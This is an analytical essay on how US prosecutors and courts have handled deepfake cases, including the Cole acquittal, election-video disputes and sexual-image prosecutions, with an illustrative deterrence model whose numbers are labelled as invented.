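Jaxen Cole, who was 21 when prosecutors charged him, is known on social media for motorcycle stunts. On 14 February 2025, a video appeared on his Instagram account that showed an officer talking to him in the police station in Laconia, New Hampshire, where he was sitting. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that the officer first asks Cole why he had been "taking off" up a hill, then tells him, "you are obviously the best at what you do", and says how much he enjoys Cole's videos. The caption read, "You think this cop will be my valentine?"

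Prosecutors alleged Cole had taken footage from the officer's body camera and digitally changed the voice. In September 2025 a grand jury indicted him on two felony counts under RSA 638:26-a, the state's deepfake law. A court spokesperson confirmed it was the first case under the law. Alexander Smeaton, the prosecutor, accused Cole of humiliating and harassing an officer with AI just to get "likes on social media". Cole rejected a plea deal from Smeaton's office.

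Before the trial, Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, told The Laconia Daily Sun that legislators had not meant the law to cover what he did, and that the state and federal constitutions protected the video as satire or parody. The law exempts satire and parody, though the text published by the State of New Hampshire defines neither. It also exempts recordings that depend largely on a person's skill at impersonating somebody without AI, so a comedian who dubbed the officer's lines in his own imitation of the voice could have posted a similar video without committing this offence.

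Martin's *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges* reports that the jury acquitted Cole in September 2026. Juries do not give reasons for an acquittal, so it is impossible to tell from the verdict alone whether the jurors accepted the satire defence or doubted another part of the case.

*New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) linked Cole's acquittal to the growing difficulty of proving that something is AI-generated. That difficulty is real, but Cole's case is a doubtful example of it. The video was allegedly an altered copy of police footage, and the police had refused to release the original because of the court proceedings. Prosecutors who have the original can play the two side by side, which is better evidence than any detection program provides.

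Two acquittals are far too few to estimate a conviction rate, but they suggest that New Hampshire's laws cover the wrong things. Kramer's calls were built to deceive voters, but the available charges depended on what counts as an election and who counts as a candidate. Cole was charged under a law that does not require proof that the accused presented the fake as real. If the offence had been passing off a fake as authentic, a jury would have had to decide whether Cole meant anyone to believe that a policeman had praised a suspect's stunt riding during questioning.

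### What prosecutors charge more often

Most criminal cases about synthetic media involve sexual offences. A mapping study for the Council of Europe found that half of the states that responded had AI-related cases or investigations, and that nearly 80% of the offences were sexual. The study counts investigations, which may not lead to convictions, and covers much more than deception, so far fewer people must have been prosecuted for passing off a fake than its headline figure suggests.

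Reported American cases follow a similar pattern. The press seems not to have reported any charges so far under the offence created by the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Digital forgery* (2025). The state's prosecutors have, however, charged people over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday’s Child Predator Section Charges Men in Beaver, Washington Counties* announced 66 felony charges against one man and 33 against another. In December 2026 a man from Doylestown, Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty in federal court to making such images with the faces of four real children, according to Thrasher's *Bucks County man pleads guilty to using AI* (2026).

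Federal prosecutors have also begun to bring cases over fake nude images of adults. In May 2026 they charged two men under a new federal law on deepfake pornography with using AI to make nude videos and photographs of famous women. *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (Offenhartz, 2026) reported the arrests.

In all these cases, prosecutors avoid the hardest parts of a passing-off case, which are showing that someone believed the images and that the accused wanted them to. Where possession is a crime, the files on a suspect's computer are most of the evidence, and police can find them in a search without needing a complaint from someone who was deceived.

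Prosecutors often rely on an ordinary offence when someone uses a fake to deceive. AP News' *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail* (2025) reports that the sentence in the Pikesville case was for disrupting school operations. That charge was available only because the victim worked in a school. If the recording had been of a shop manager, prosecutors would have needed a different charge.

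The newest offences may also lack reported cases because they are so recent. Washington's took effect on 27 July 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability*. Cole's case took 19 months from the post to the verdict. At that pace, a person who passed off a fake in Washington in August 2025 would get a verdict in March 2027, although less serious charges usually move faster.

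Victims who sue may be more likely than prosecutors to succeed against people who only spread a fake. The rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued a blogger, Milagro Cooper, over a sexually explicit deepfake. She alleged that Cooper had "liked" the video on X and then told her followers to look at her likes, but not that Cooper had made it. TheGrio's *‘I’m just happy’* (2025) reports that a jury found Cooper liable in late 2025 and awarded $75,000, which the judge reduced to $59,000. Pennsylvania's digital forgery offence would apparently not cover someone in Cooper's position. A civil claimant also needs to prove her case only on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt.

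### Campaign videos

By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the 2026 American election campaign. More than 70% of them, or over 150, did not disclose the use of AI, Fortune reported that month in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Not all of these were deceptive, because some campaigns merely used AI in place of stock footage. But if even one in ten showed a real person saying something invented, this incomplete count would include at least 15 possible cases.

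Attempts to enforce election deepfake laws that autumn were mostly unsuccessful. In Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp complained about an AI-generated video from the Independence Institute, a think tank, that showed her as a grocery cashier. A hearing officer dismissed the complaint in November because the law protected the video as parody and satire, and Kipp cannot file it again. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) notes that two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review.

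In September, U.S. District Judge Susan Watters ruled that Montana's new deepfake law violated the First Amendment, siding with a political action committee accused of breaking it, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The same month, a federal judge in Vermont blocked the state from investigating a person who made a satirical AI video about a member of Congress, WCBM's *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (2026) reported.

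None of the three disputes reached a jury, and two involved satire. People who are sure their speech is lawful are more willing to fight in court than people who have lied about a polling date, so these cases may understate what a narrow law could achieve. They still give reason to worry about how officials use broad laws.

### Where cases are lost

Many deceptions never lead to a complaint. A voter who stays at home because of a fake video may never learn that it was fake, or may feel too foolish to report it. The official in the election video has a reason to go to the police, but if the video is posted in a private group, she may not hear about it before it misleads voters. Companies that lose money may prefer to keep quiet to protect their reputations.

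Police then have to find out who was responsible, which was fairly easy in the best-known cases. Cole's video was on his own accounts. In February 2024, weeks after the calls, the magician who made the Biden recording told NBC News that Kramer had hired him. Detectives in the Pikesville case traced an email account to the athletic director's phone number. These cases are a biased sample, because careful offenders are less likely to end up in court or in the news.

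An offence that covers people who pass off fakes helps at this stage, because police who cannot trace a video to its maker may still be able to trace the account that presented it as real. The Bank of England could similarly prosecute people who spent forged notes without finding the printer. Such an offence also helps when different people make and pass a fake, because the maker can become a witness against the passer, as the magician's story shows.

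Police may be unable to arrest a suspect who lives abroad even if they know his name. The fraudsters who deceived the engineering firm Arup committed a serious crime under existing law. Police are stopped in such cases because it is hard to trace people and money across borders and to get another government to arrest somebody. Creating an additional offence for the same conduct does not make this easier.

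If a suspect reaches court, the prosecutor has to prove that the recording is synthetic. The best evidence is often a genuine recording to compare it with. In the Alameda County housing case, the judge compared the deepfake testimony with a real video of the same witness, according to Frank on Fraud's *Deepfake Fraud Testimony Caught In Court By Judge*. If the recording shows an invented event, there may be no genuine one to compare it with, and detection programs are too unreliable to prove a criminal case on their own.

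Prosecutors can also be wrong about what is fake. In March 2021 Matthew Weintraub, the district attorney of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused a cheerleader's mother of using AI to fabricate images and videos of her daughter's teammates. His press conference on the allegations drew enormous attention, according to Gizmodo. Prosecutors later abandoned the deepfake claim, and the woman sued for defamation. If police charge people with passing off deepfakes more often, they will sometimes mistake genuine recordings for fakes and may accuse someone who is telling the truth.

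The last obstacle is usually proving intent. An accused person can easily offer a public-spirited motive, as Kramer did, and a prosecutor can seldom disprove it directly. Requiring only knowledge would remove this obstacle, but such an offence faces free-speech problems in the United States.

### What a new offence could change

In Gary Becker's model of deterrence, a person commits a crime if he expects to gain more than the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost to him. For a deceptive recording, that chance is itself a product:

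chance of punishment = *R* × *I* × *B* × *G*

Here *R* is the chance that somebody reports the deception, *I* the chance that police then identify the offender, *B* the chance that a prosecutor charges him and gets him to court, and *G* the chance that the court finds him guilty. The table applies the formula to three kinds of offender, under existing law and under a new offence of knowingly presenting a synthetic recording as genuine. The numbers are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates.

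| Offender and law | *R* | *I* | *B* | *G* | Chance of punishment | Cost if punished | Expected cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic hoaxer, existing law | 40% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 3% | $20,000 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Domestic hoaxer, new offence | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 9% | $20,000 | $1,800 | $1,000 |
| Campaign, existing law | 90% | 90% | 10% | 20% | 1.6% | $200,000 | $3,240 | $50,000 |
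| Campaign, new offence | 90% | 90% | 20% | 25% | 4.1% | $200,000 | $8,100 | $50,000 |
| Overseas fraud ring, existing law | 50% | 10% | 5% | 80% | 0.2% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Overseas fraud ring, new offence | 50% | 10% | 5% | 80% | 0.2% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $500,000 |

The domestic hoaxer is someone like the man with the election video. Existing law often gives prosecutors no suitable charge to bring against him. In the model, the new offence doubles the chance that he is prosecuted and makes conviction more likely if he is. His expected cost rises from $600 to $1,800, which is more than the $1,000 the hoax is worth to him, so he gives it up.

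With a 9% chance of punishment, any penalty the would-be offender would pay a little over $11,000 to avoid is enough to deter him, so a long sentence is not necessary. Under existing law, the chance is 3%, and the penalty would have to be one he would pay more than $33,000 to avoid.

The campaign is easy to identify, and its opponents will complain at once. It escapes punishment because prosecutors are wary of political cases and because it can often argue that its video was satire or that the law is unconstitutional. The new offence multiplies its expected cost by two and a half, but that is still less than a fifth of what it stands to gain. A heavier penalty could work here because the culprit is easy to find. If the candidate also forfeited his office on conviction, as Minnesota's law provides, and valued the total loss at $2 million, the expected cost under the new offence would be $81,000.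 It is unsettled whether courts will allow that penalty. A campaign may worry more about losing votes if journalists expose the fake than about any legal penalty.

Nothing changes for the fraud ring, because its members are already guilty of fraud, and 80% of those who reach court in the example are convicted. Doubling the sentence would raise the expected cost only to $4,000. With the current sentence, the chance of punishment would have to be 50%, or 250 times as high, to match a gain of $500,000. Only better cooperation between police forces and banks could bring it close to that.

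Whether the new offence deters the hoaxer depends heavily on how often people report hoaxes. If they reported 10% instead of 40%, his expected cost under the offence would be $450, and he would go ahead. With the other numbers unchanged, the offence deters him only if people report more than about 22%. An election office might therefore do as much to deter him by telling voters where to send suspicious videos as legislators did by creating the offence.

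The formula also gives equal weight to every stage, although people probably don't. Daniel Nagin found that the evidence of deterrence is strongest for the chance of getting caught and weaker for what happens afterwards. In the example, the new offence raises only *B* and *G*, which come after the hoaxer is caught, so it is likely to deter him less than the threefold increase in his expected cost implies.
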